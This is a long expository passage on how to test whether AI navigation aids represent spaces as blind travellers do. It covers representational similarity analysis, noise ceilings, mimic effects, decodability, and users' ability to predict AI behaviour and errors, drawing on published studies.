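A machine reaches this ceiling by reproducing the group's average answers. For ten travellers who agree at 0.60, the ceiling is √0.64, or 0.80. For a very large group with the same level of agreement, it falls to about 0.77.

A machine can therefore score higher than 0.60, because averaging cancels out some of each person's quirks. But 0.60 is a useful benchmark, since a machine with that score matches the travellers about as well as they match one another. The ceiling of 0.80 is slightly too high, because each traveller's own answers are part of the average. If the group is uniform, a machine that reproduces the average of nine travellers should score about 0.75 with the tenth.

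The divided group has the same ceiling of 0.80, but a machine can reach it only by averaging the cane users' answers with the guide-dog users'. No traveller thinks of the lobby that way. A machine that reproduces the cane users' average would score 0.96 with cane users and 0.38 with guide-dog users, or 0.67 overall. It would look like a worse match for "blind travellers", although it represents the lobby almost exactly as half of them do.

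People who share a mental model can still show low agreement if they answer inconsistently. If different travellers' answers correlate at 0.60, and each traveller's own answers also correlate at only 0.60 when she takes the test twice, inconsistency alone could explain the low agreement. If her two sets of answers correlate at 0.90 instead, the estimated agreement without inconsistency is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, which still leaves real differences between travellers.

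### Comparing the machine with other groups

Suppose the machine's average correlation is 0.50 with the blind travellers and 0.55 with ten sighted people who answered the same questions. A designer who had only the first figure might report a good match, since the blind travellers agree with one another at 0.60.

The designer can still say that the machine has something in common with blind travellers, but not that it represents the lobby in a way specific to them, because it matches sighted people at least as well. Much of its score may come from things that almost everyone would say, such as that the door and the lifts are far apart. To pass this contrast test, a machine has to match its target group clearly better than it matches other groups.

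The result doesn't prove that the machine matches the sighted view better either. With ten people in each group, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. The comparison also depends on the sighted group's ceiling. If sighted people also agree with one another at 0.60, the machine reaches 69% of their ceiling and 63% of the blind travellers' ceiling. If sighted people agree at 0.80, their ceiling is 0.91 and the machine reaches only 61% of it, so the two matches are about equally good. Neither case shows the clear advantage for blind travellers that the designer's claim requires.

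A machine can fail the contrast test and still contain something specific to blind users. The percentages of the ceiling are also the machine's correlations with each group's average answers, so a researcher can calculate how much of its match with blind travellers remains after removing what sighted people's answers predict. Suppose both groups agree internally at 0.60. The remaining correlation is 0.28 if the two groups' averages correlate at 0.70, but only 0.02 if they correlate at 0.90. Ten pairs of features are far too few to estimate this reliably, so a real study would need a longer list.

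The choice of questions can decide the outcome of the test, because no machine can match one group better than another if everyone gives the same answers. The disagreements Williams and colleagues found are a good source of questions, such as whether the open floor belongs with the easy or the hard parts of a route. But guide-dog users might side with sighted people on these questions, so if the machine is meant for cane users, the researcher should compare it with guide-dog users as well as sighted people.

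### Blindfolded people and sighted raters

Researchers often replace some or all of the blind participants with other people. These substitutes are good enough for testing a claimed match if their answers agree with blind travellers' answers about as well as those travellers agree with one another. Most available comparisons are of the two groups' performance, which is weaker evidence because people with different mental models can perform equally well.

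Sighted people in blindfolds sometimes perform very similarly to blind people. In *Navigation Using Sensory Substitution in Real and Virtual Mazes*, people blind from birth, people with low vision or late blindness, and blindfolded sighted people all learned to solve a complex maze using the EyeCane, a device that signals how far away things are. Independent assessors could usually tell whether a participant had drawn a route early or late in the experiment, but not which group the participant belonged to. However, everyone had to rely on the same distance information, and a maze allows little variation in how people travel.

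Giudice, Guenther and colleagues (2020), in *Use of an indoor navigation system by sighted and blind travelers*, also report similar performance among sighted people and blind and visually impaired people below and above the age of 60. Participants followed routes through a complex building, hearing spoken descriptions either as they walked or only at the start. The result suggests that sighted people can help to show whether such descriptions get someone to a destination, but it doesn't show that the groups mentally organise the building in the same way.

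Other studies found differences between blind and sighted people that would mislead a designer. *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions* compared learning a short path with a guide to learning it alone by walking towards sounds. Only the blind participants did better with a guide, so a designer who tested only sighted people would have concluded that guidance made no difference. In *Blindness enhances auditory obstacle circumvention*, sighted people using a device that converts distance into other signals generally passed an obstacle on the side with more room, but blind people who did not use echolocation didn't always do so. A machine that predicts its user will choose the roomier side might therefore be accurate for sighted testers but inaccurate for some blind users.

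A person who has just put on a blindfold is also a beginner at travelling without sight. The echolocation results suggest that she may be a reasonable substitute for someone newly blind but a poor one for an expert. This matters when blindfolded people make up most of a sample. *The Cost of Knowing* tested canes with added obstacle alerts on six visually impaired and ten blindfolded people, so an average over all sixteen would mostly describe the blindfolded participants.

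Sighted raters only judge descriptions or instructions, and don't even have to walk without sight. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the companions misjudged what helps a cane user even though they knew the person they walked with. Raters who have never met a blind traveller are unlikely to do better.

In *Beyond the Cane*, Hoogsteen (2022) used a more direct method. Thirteen cane users, five of them blind from early in life, walked through a city and asked the experimenter questions to get the information they needed. In a second experiment, they scored scene descriptions and navigation instructions. The questions are especially useful for testing a match because they show distinctions that a sighted rater might not think to include, such as whether there is a wall to follow.

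### Instructors and simulated users

O&M instructors know far more about blind travel than most sighted people do, and researchers often rely on them. *GuideTWSI* (2026), which presents a collection of images for recognising tactile paving, began with a study of two guide-dog handlers and five professionals (four guide-dog trainers and one O&M specialist).

The two studies by Blokland and colleagues suggest that instructors are reliable on some topics. Instructors and travellers gave similar accounts of how canes and guide dogs differ. One instructor discouraged clients from counting steps, and travellers also said they usually preferred other strategies.

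The instructors and the travellers emphasised different senses. Several instructors concentrated on touch, and one explained that walls and other edges are reliable, whereas smells or the direction of the sun often aren't. The travellers mentioned hearing 214 times and touch only 95 times. A designer might therefore build a machine around edges after asking these instructors, but around sounds after asking the travellers.

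The difference may be smaller than it looks. The instructors were describing how they teach, while the travellers were describing routes they already knew, and they weren't talking about the same people. A count of mentions also doesn't measure importance, because a talkative person can raise the count a lot.

Instructors can also be wrong about their own clients. Some told Blokland and colleagues that they had assumed a client could see an obstacle when she couldn't, or had been surprised by what a client could see. But instructors may notice habits that travellers can't report. One traveller realised that she normally found her way by the distant sound of a motorway only after it was closed for construction and she got lost on a very familiar route. Instructors are therefore useful for suggesting questions, but travellers should be the ones to answer them.

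Simulated users are cheaper still, but their behaviour depends on the data used to build them. Hernisa Kacorri, who helped create the BlindWays dataset of blind pedestrians' movements, says in *Capturing How Blind Pedestrians Navigate Their Environments to Expand Accessibility* (University of Maryland College of Information) that most datasets and models of human movement include only sighted people. A simulated pedestrian built from such data may walk around a wall that a cane user would walk towards. If the AI being tested learned from similar data, it could closely match the simulated pedestrian without either resembling a blind pedestrian.

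## How can a model's internal states be compared with people's judgements?

To compare a machine with a group of travellers, a researcher needs a dissimilarity matrix for each. The travellers' matrix comes from their judgements of pairs or triads, while the machine's has to come from its internal states, such as the activity of the units in a neural network, which have no labels such as "wall within reach".

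*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree, and breaks a study of it into five components. The researcher chooses the two systems and the data, which are the stimuli shown to both. She then takes measurements from each system, such as ratings from the travellers and unit activity from the network. She may convert these into an embedding, a set of numbers that makes similarity easy to calculate. An alignment function then turns the two sets of numbers into a single score.

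Each of these choices can change the score. In the lobby, she might use four features or forty, and she has to decide which of the network's layers to measure.

### Comparing two matrices

A widely used alignment function is representational similarity analysis (RSA). The researcher shows the network each stimulus i and records the activity of all the units in one layer as a list of numbers, h(i). A common measure of the dissimilarity between two stimuli is

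D_M(i, j) = 1 − r(h(i), h(j))

where r is Pearson's correlation. If D_H(i, j) is the dissimilarity according to people, then

RSA score = ρ(D_H, D_M)

where ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation, calculated over all the pairs. Spearman's correlation ranks the pairs from most to least alike in each matrix and compares the ranks. For m pairs without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

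A big advantage of comparing matrices, as *Representational geometry* explains, is that the researcher doesn't have to match the parts of one system to the parts of the other. Nobody could say which part of a traveller's mental model corresponds to a particular unit in a network, but the researcher can make a table for each system showing how different each pair of items is, such as the desk and the lifts.

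Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, define alignment with triplets instead. A triplet is a question of the form "Is i closer to j than to k?" With n stimuli, there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 such questions, and

alignment = 1 − (questions with different answers) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2)

The triplet score is the share of questions on which the person and the machine agree. Two systems that answered at random would agree on about half of the questions, so a triplet score of 0.5 is as bad as a correlation of 0.

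### A score of 0.83

Suppose a group of cane users judge how differently they use four features of the lobby: the south wall, the east wall, the desk and the lifts. Machine C, another invented machine, represents each feature only by its area. The south wall covers 60 square metres, the east wall 45, the lift doors 6 and the front of the desk 3. For Machine C, the dissimilarity of two features is the difference between their areas.

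| Pair | Cane users' rank | Difference in area (m²) | Machine C's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| South wall, east wall | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Desk, lifts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| East wall, desk | 3 | 42 | 4 |
| East wall, lifts | 4 | 39 | 3 |
| South wall, desk | 5 | 57 | 6 |
| South wall, lifts | 6 | 54 | 5 |

The cane users find the two walls most alike because they follow both. They think the desk is more like a wall than the lifts are, because they can run a cane along the desk but have to listen for the lifts.

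Every pair's two ranks differ by 1, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. The triplet score is also 0.83, because Machine C agrees with the cane users on 10 of the 12 questions. It gets the other two wrong because it puts each wall closer to the lifts than to the desk. Triplets only compare pairs that share a feature, so they don't cover whether the two walls are more alike than the desk and the lifts are. Machine C gets that comparison wrong too.

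A correlation of 0.83 is weak evidence of a match when it is based on only four features. There are only 24 ways to assign the four areas to the four features, and three of them give a correlation of 0.83 or higher. Shuffling the areas at random would therefore produce a correlation at least this high one time in eight.

### What the score leaves open

Using more features would reduce the role of luck, but Machine C has a worse problem. It contains no information about canes and scores well because the big things in this set happen to be the ones a cane user can follow.

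Two systems can respond to entirely different properties of the stimuli and still produce similar matrices if stimuli that are alike in one property are also alike in the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In one of their examples, one system responds only to shininess and the other only to shape. Balloons and light bulbs are similar in both respects, and dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two systems' matrices would correlate.

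The researcher can expose the difference with new stimuli, for example by keeping the south wall and adding a 48-square-metre skylight, a 4-square-metre raised guide strip on the floor, and a 1-square-metre picture that hangs beyond a cane's reach.

| Pair | Cane users' rank | Difference in area (m²) | Machine C's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| South wall, guide strip | 1 | 56 | 5 |
| Skylight, picture | 2 | 47 | 4 |
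| Guide strip, picture | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Skylight, guide strip | 4 | 44 | 3 |
| South wall, picture | 5 | 59 | 6 |
| South wall, skylight | 6 | 12 | 2 |

The cane users now group the wall with the strip, because they can follow both, and the skylight with the picture, because they touch neither. Machine C groups the wall with the skylight, so its correlation with the cane users falls to −0.20, although neither the machine nor the people have changed. Having a thousand more cane users judge the original four features would not have revealed this mismatch.

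### Networks that read a single pixel

Dujmović and colleagues showed that the mimic effect can occur in real neural networks. They trained one copy of an image classifier on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained other copies on photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance on ordinary ones, so they had learned to rely on the pixel and almost nothing else.

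In one version, the researchers put the pixels for two categories close together if the ordinary network treated those categories as similar. On the altered photographs, the pixel-reading network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. In another version, they chose pixel positions unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities. The score was much lower, even though the pixel-reading network in that version depended on the pixel just as much.

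They then replaced the ordinary network with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. A network that relied on a small white patch in each image matched these recordings as well as a network trained on the unaltered images did.

A pixel-reading network can match brain recordings even when the pixels aren't placed to fit the target matrix, as they were in these stimuli. In another experiment, the researchers placed the pixels by category alone, with animate things near one another and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. The network then matched recordings from the human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Everyday things fall into nested categories like these, and members of a category tend to share many properties. The walls of a lobby, for example, are long, hard, fixed and silent as well as useful to follow.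 Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that such confounds explain any published match, only that they plausibly could.

Some philosophers would reject this criticism because they hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations, a view called holism. On this view, two systems with the same pattern of similarities represent the world in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern changes with the stimuli, and that researchers usually want to know which properties a system responds to. Designers of navigation aids also want to know this, because a system that treats a skylight like a wall may tell someone to follow the skylight.

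Similarities among the stimuli can also inflate a score, even without any particular confound. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even random networks can look alike, because images that are similar as inputs tend to remain similar a layer later. The paper corrects for this in centred kernel alignment, another similarity score. In an example with 20 photographs, the corrected score was 0.43 for two random networks and 0.72 for a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. A simple precaution is to calculate the score for an untrained copy of the model as well. If the untrained copy scores nearly as high, little of the match comes from what the model has learned.

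### Distinctions that barely affect the score

RSA can also miss distinctions that a model makes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular digit was a 1, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other digits were 1s. The networks learned to answer both perfectly, even for strings they had not seen.

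The researchers then examined the layer just before the output. The answer to the easy question accounted for more than half of the variation in the units' activity, while the answer to the hard one accounted for only about 5%. This is partly because networks learn easy distinctions first. There are also more ways to encode a hard distinction, so its effect on the units' activity is less consistent.

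Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show that representational similarity analysis (RSA) can misrepresent how similar two networks' computations are. They compared networks trained to answer an easy question, a hard question, or both. By RSA's measure, networks that answered both were very similar to those that answered only the easy question and very different from those that answered only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question weren't even particularly similar to one another by this measure, although they all computed the same thing.

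A machine can probably compute the difference between a wall and open floor in the lobby easily. Telling which of two identical carpet edges leads to the lifts is harder, because the answer depends on where the traveller came from. A machine that made only the easy distinction might score about as high on RSA as one that made both, so a designer who used RSA to choose between them could easily pick the wrong one.

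She can't correct for this by assuming that the simplest feature always dominates. When Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object, colour was the easiest to learn. It dominated in one type of network, but shape dominated in another.

Nobody knows whether people's representations have a similar bias. If they do, two travellers could agree closely because they share the easy distinctions, even if they represent the hard ones differently. A machine could then match the travellers as well as they match each other and still lack distinctions that all of them use.

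### Equally good machines with different matrices

A machine can make every distinction it needs and still get a misleadingly low score. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* for stimuli with a symmetry, such as the set of directions around a circle, which stays the same after any rotation.

Their simplest example has four units that track a direction, such as the way a traveller is facing. Each unit responds most strongly when she faces its preferred direction, less as she turns away from it, and not at all once she is 90 degrees away. In one machine, the preferred directions are north, east, south and west. In another, all four are rotated by an angle φ. Both machines can recover her direction exactly.

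The researchers measure the similarity of two directions by multiplying each unit's activity for one direction by its activity for the other and adding up the results. For neighbouring compass directions, such as north and east, the similarity is

sin φ × cos φ

and for opposite ones it is 0. If φ is 0, north is exactly as different from east as it is from south. If φ is 45 degrees, north and east have a similarity of 0.5, while north and south still have none. Someone who thinks of north as closer to east than to south would agree with the turned machine but not with the other one, even though both keep track of her equally well.

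The general proof shows that turning a representation in this way does not affect how well a machine can do any task that respects the symmetry, as long as its readout turns as well. But it also shows that the similarity matrix stays the same only if the new pattern of activity is a rotation or reflection of the old one, which is not the case for many ordinary networks.

The proof covers only tasks in which no direction is special. In a lobby, the directions along the walls are special to someone who walks along them, so the angle of the units' preferences might matter. Before treating a low score as evidence against a match, the researcher should check whether the difference between the matrices affects anything the machine does for its user.

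### Adjusting the machine to fit

Researchers can deal with neglected features by reweighting the network's units until the resulting similarities fit people's judgements as closely as possible. Muttenthaler and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two systems. One devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and the other does the opposite. Under RSA they would score as very dissimilar, although they contain the same information. They would score as identical under regression, which predicts one system's activity from the other's and can reweight it freely.

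But fitting models this flexibly makes them harder to tell apart. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three photographs was the odd one out. They first reweighted each model to fit the human judgements. Then they had one model generate artificial answers and added enough randomness to make them as variable as human answers, which agree for only about two-thirds of the sets of photographs. Finally, they fitted all 20 original models to the artificial answers and checked which model best predicted new artificial answers.

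The method should have picked the model that had generated the answers. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80% of the time, though this was far better than the 5% expected by chance. It did worse with less data, and no study of blind travellers will collect millions of judgements. Avitan and Golan also found a sharp trade-off, since more freedom to adjust the models improved the models' predictions but made it harder to identify the right one.

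Reweighting also changes what we can conclude from a match. If a machine matches cane users' judgements only after a researcher has multiplied the influence of a few units by fifty, the machine contains enough information to reproduce those judgements, but it may not give that information the same weight when it chooses a route.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Information is decodable if a simple function can recover it from a network's activity. The taxi's position was decodable in the Manhattan models, for example. Information can be decodable even in an untrained network.

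Lampinen, Chan and Hermann could read the answer to their easy question from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The digit was in the input, and the network's random connections preserved enough of it to be recovered, even though the network can't have learned to use it.

For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues count decodable activity as a representation only if changing it also changes the system's behaviour as expected.

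To make such a change, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann calculated the expected activity when the answer to a question was yes and subtracted the expected activity when it was no. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the network processed new strings. With the difference for the easy question, they could reverse every answer to that question without affecting the answers to the hard one. The difference for the hard question worked the same way unless the change was extremely large. The network clearly used the hard distinction, although it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Reversing the hard answers took a much smaller change than reversing the easy ones.

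A researcher could do the same with a neural-network navigation aid. She would calculate the difference in the network's activity between places with a wall within reach and places without one, then add that difference to the network's activity while the traveller stands on open floor. If the aid uses the distinction as a cane user does, its instruction should change to something like "follow the wall on your right". If the instruction changes to "keep left, away from the wall", the aid uses the distinction in the opposite way. If the instruction doesn't change, that pattern of activity probably doesn't affect it, but the network could still encode the wall in another form that she hasn't found.

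### When only the outputs are available

Many navigation aids depend on commercial models that return text but don't expose their internal activity. Researchers can't decode or edit that activity, but they can give such a model the same judgement tasks they give people.

Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compared language models' and people's ratings of how related words are. Eight people had rated all 2,211 pairs of 67 words for everyday things. The researchers asked the models to rate the same pairs from 0 to 100 and compared the matrices of ratings using representational similarity analysis (RSA). In some runs, they gave the model a name and title, such as "Ms. Garcia", to simulate different participants. GPT-4o came closest to the people's average ratings. Like the other models, though,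 it agreed only moderately with any one person, and no model reproduced the variation between people.

If a model's judgements differ consistently from people's, the model must either represent the stimuli differently or turn its representation into an answer differently. Matching judgements don't show that the representations match, because networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

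Rating is also a different task from giving directions. A language model was probably trained on plenty of advice about cane travel, so it may rate a wall as very useful to a cane user. It might still send her across the open floor when she asks for directions. The researcher should therefore check whether the model's directions are consistent with its ratings, because the traveller will act on the directions.

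When the researcher can't edit the model's internal states, she can change its input instead. She gives the model two descriptions or images of the lobby that differ only in whether a wall is within the traveller's reach. If the directions stay the same in many such pairs where a cane user would act differently, the model doesn't use the distinction as a cane user does in those scenes. If the directions change as they should, they depend on the wall or on something that changed along with it, such as a dark strip at the edge of the image. The researcher can narrow this down by varying the wall's colour and lighting, or by replacing it with a rail.

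From outputs alone, she can tell that the model acts as if it made the distinction in the scenes she tried, but she can't tell which internal state is responsible or whether there is a single one.

The choice of scenes matters as much here as for RSA. Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments that change one property at a time, and stimuli for which rival explanations make different predictions. The skylight and the guide strip are stimuli of this kind. If the model directs the traveller along the strip and ignores the skylight, it can't be choosing what to follow by size alone.

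## Can users predict what the system will do?

A traveller has to learn about her navigation aid from what it does, like a researcher who can't look inside a model. If the aid represents the lobby as she does, she should find it easier to predict what it will do next. Researchers can check this with a prediction test, in which users say in advance what the system will do or whether it will succeed.

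A prediction test measures the user's mental model of the system, not of the task, so a good score doesn't show that the user and the system represent the task the same way. After a week with Machine A, the woman with the long cane may notice that it sends her straight towards her destination unless something is in the way. She can then predict most of its instructions, although she still thinks of the lobby as walls with places along them.

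### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest test is to forecast the next action. A researcher stops the traveller at the desk before the aid speaks and asks what it will say. The score is the share of forecasts that are right, but this means little without a base rate, which is what someone would score by always giving the most common answer. If the aid says "keep going" 80% of the time, a person who knows nothing else about it can score 80%. A simple correction is

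corrected score = (share right − base rate) / (1 − base rate)

If the base rate is 80%, a traveller who predicts correctly 85% of the time scores (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, only a quarter of the possible improvement over the base rate.

Users can also forecast success or failure, often as a probability. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If the aid is right 80% of the time, always saying "50%" scores 0.25 and always saying "80%" scores 0.16. The traveller must score below 0.16 to show that she can tell which instructions will be wrong.

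In the most demanding test, users predict how a changed input would affect the aid's instructions. The researcher might ask, "If a luggage trolley blocked the east wall, would the aid still send you past the desk?" Most small changes don't alter the instructions, so a user could score well by always answering "no change". If the researcher picks changes so that half of them alter the instructions, always giving the same answer scores only 50%.

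Changing the input can show that a user's mental model predicts the system only in familiar situations. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, trained an AI to play the video game Amidar. It seemed to dodge enemies, sometimes by turning into a side street at the last moment. An observer who assumed that it was avoiding them could probably have predicted many of its moves. But its score fell sharply when the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, because it had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met.

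The format of the questions matters too. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they couldn't have produced. They tested 70 people on a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies. Most of the questions were open-ended, and the rest had at least four options plus "I don't know". The median score was 40% before people used the dashboard and 43% after, but most people correctly identified the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. People's sense of how well they understood the fairness measures depended on prior familiarity, not on their actual understanding, so asking users whether they find a system predictable can't replace testing them.

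### Errors that are easy to learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to test whether people could predict when an AI would succeed. Online workers decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. If they accepted the advice, they earned 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

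For example, Marvin might fail on every small circle. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and eventually worked out that the colour didn't matter.

The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game. Workers scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider.

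The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the pattern, whether on all, 85% or 70% of them, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%, although less consistent errors made Marvin harder to trust. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%.

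The payments may explain part of this last result. For an object outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice was worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on such objects, so even a worker who understood Marvin well had little to gain by trusting it. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which may have removed some people who tried to learn the pattern and couldn't.

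Errors can seem random to a user because the system relies on features she doesn't perceive. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. Suppose a navigation aid fails to detect dark walls. A sighted engineer might soon notice the pattern, but to a blind traveller the aid would seem to miss walls at random, because dark and light walls feel the same.

This is the best argument in these studies that a match should help users predict a system. But Bansal and colleagues did not vary the mismatch separately from the randomness of the errors, so their experiment doesn't test this argument. The example of the dark walls also shows that a match in how the aid plans a route may not be enough. Even if the aid used walls and landmarks exactly as the traveller does, she couldn't predict its errors if they depended on colour.

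A designer might accept a less accurate system if its errors are easier to predict. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) explored a related trade-off in simulations in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They assumed that a rational user accepts the AI's advice when its stated confidence is above a threshold, 75% in the main simulations, and otherwise does the task herself, which incurs a penalty. They trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of accuracy. On an artificial dataset, one classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the average payoff calculated from actual outcomes rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On all four real datasets, however, that payoff fell. A less accurate system can therefore be a better teammate, but such a system is hard to train. The simulations also included no real users.

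Few studies have compared different patterns of errors, according to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026). Bansal and colleagues' game is also much simpler than a lobby, where a traveller may not find out whether an instruction was wrong until she has walked some distance.

### When the system changes

A user's forecasts can become less accurate when the system improves. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), workers played 150 rounds of the same game. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned an average of 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per round, the same as always pressing "compute". To make a profit, workers therefore had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

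Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects they had learned to trust Marvin with. These workers had a more accurate Marvin than workers who never got an update, but they scored lower because they had to relearn when to trust it.

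The researchers measure the compatibility of an update by the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved performance every time, but average compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also got right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalising new errors during training could make updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility caused little loss of performance.

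An update to a navigation aid could make the traveller's predictions of its behaviour less accurate even if its representation of the lobby stays the same. If the new version detects glass doors but misses open lift doors, she has to relearn when to distrust it.

A system that learns while people watch keeps changing, and observers may misread the changes. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) re-examined 816 statements from an earlier study about how such systems learn. Observers often mistook exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn, making comments such as "It didn't learn anything". A system that learns by trial and error may be learning a lot while it appears to fail, and an observer who expects it to keep failing will be wrong when its behaviour improves.

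Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal that shows how much the system is revising its estimates of future reward. In a simulation of a cleaning robot, the signal peaked before the rewards visibly increased. They haven't tested whether the signal helps people predict anything.

### What people expect of language models

People also bring expectations about AI in general to a system they have never used. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers had chosen AIs and people with similar accuracy on each topic. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions per set, compared with 0.8 for the other person.

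The remaining participants saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates improved most during the first four to six sets and then changed slowly. By the end, they still expected the more accurate AIs to get about 0.6 more questions right than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts a score from the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They used it to model ability and difficulty as participants perceived them. A model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the estimates better than one with a single ability, so participants noticed that an AI was stronger in some topics than in others. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more even across topics than a person's, although the true profiles were similar, and feedback only partly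 corrected this.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the "human generalisation function", their term for how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change it. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

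This way of generalising can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user may reasonably conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics and give it calculus questions it can't answer. It will then make more errors in use than the first model.

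To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict how people revise their estimates, and used its predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored each prediction with

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the predicted belief that it would be right, and α sets how much more its failures count. They then rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a model when she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure.

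| Model | Score at 50% threshold | Score at 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models tested at the 50% threshold and lowest at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The differences at the 99% threshold are small, however. The score there depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. By this measure, people's predicted confidence in the wrong answers was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Someone who always said "50%" would have scored 0.5 at either threshold, better than every model's score at the 99% threshold. The clearer finding is that people's predicted beliefs were a poor guide to failure for all eight models, including GPT-4, despite its greater ability.

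Current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would get many of these questions right, so the scores are weak evidence about them. But their abilities may still be uneven. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' performance varied greatly between prediction tasks that used the same dataset. A user who saw a model do well on one task would have had little reason to expect it to do well on another. The models' own answers were a better guide to their accuracy, since models tended to be more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities.

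Rare failures may also be harder to learn to predict. If an aid fails once in a hundred instructions, a traveller who always expects success will be right 99% of the time. But after a week she may have seen too few failures to notice what they have in common.

### Practice, skill and explanations

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn when a speech translator fails. They gave 45 people 16 passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. Participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation before a separate AI used the translation to answer a question about the passage. If the AI answered correctly, participants earned 12 points if they had replaced nothing, 9 if they had replaced one sentence out of four, and 0 if they had replaced everything.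 If it answered incorrectly, they lost 6 points.

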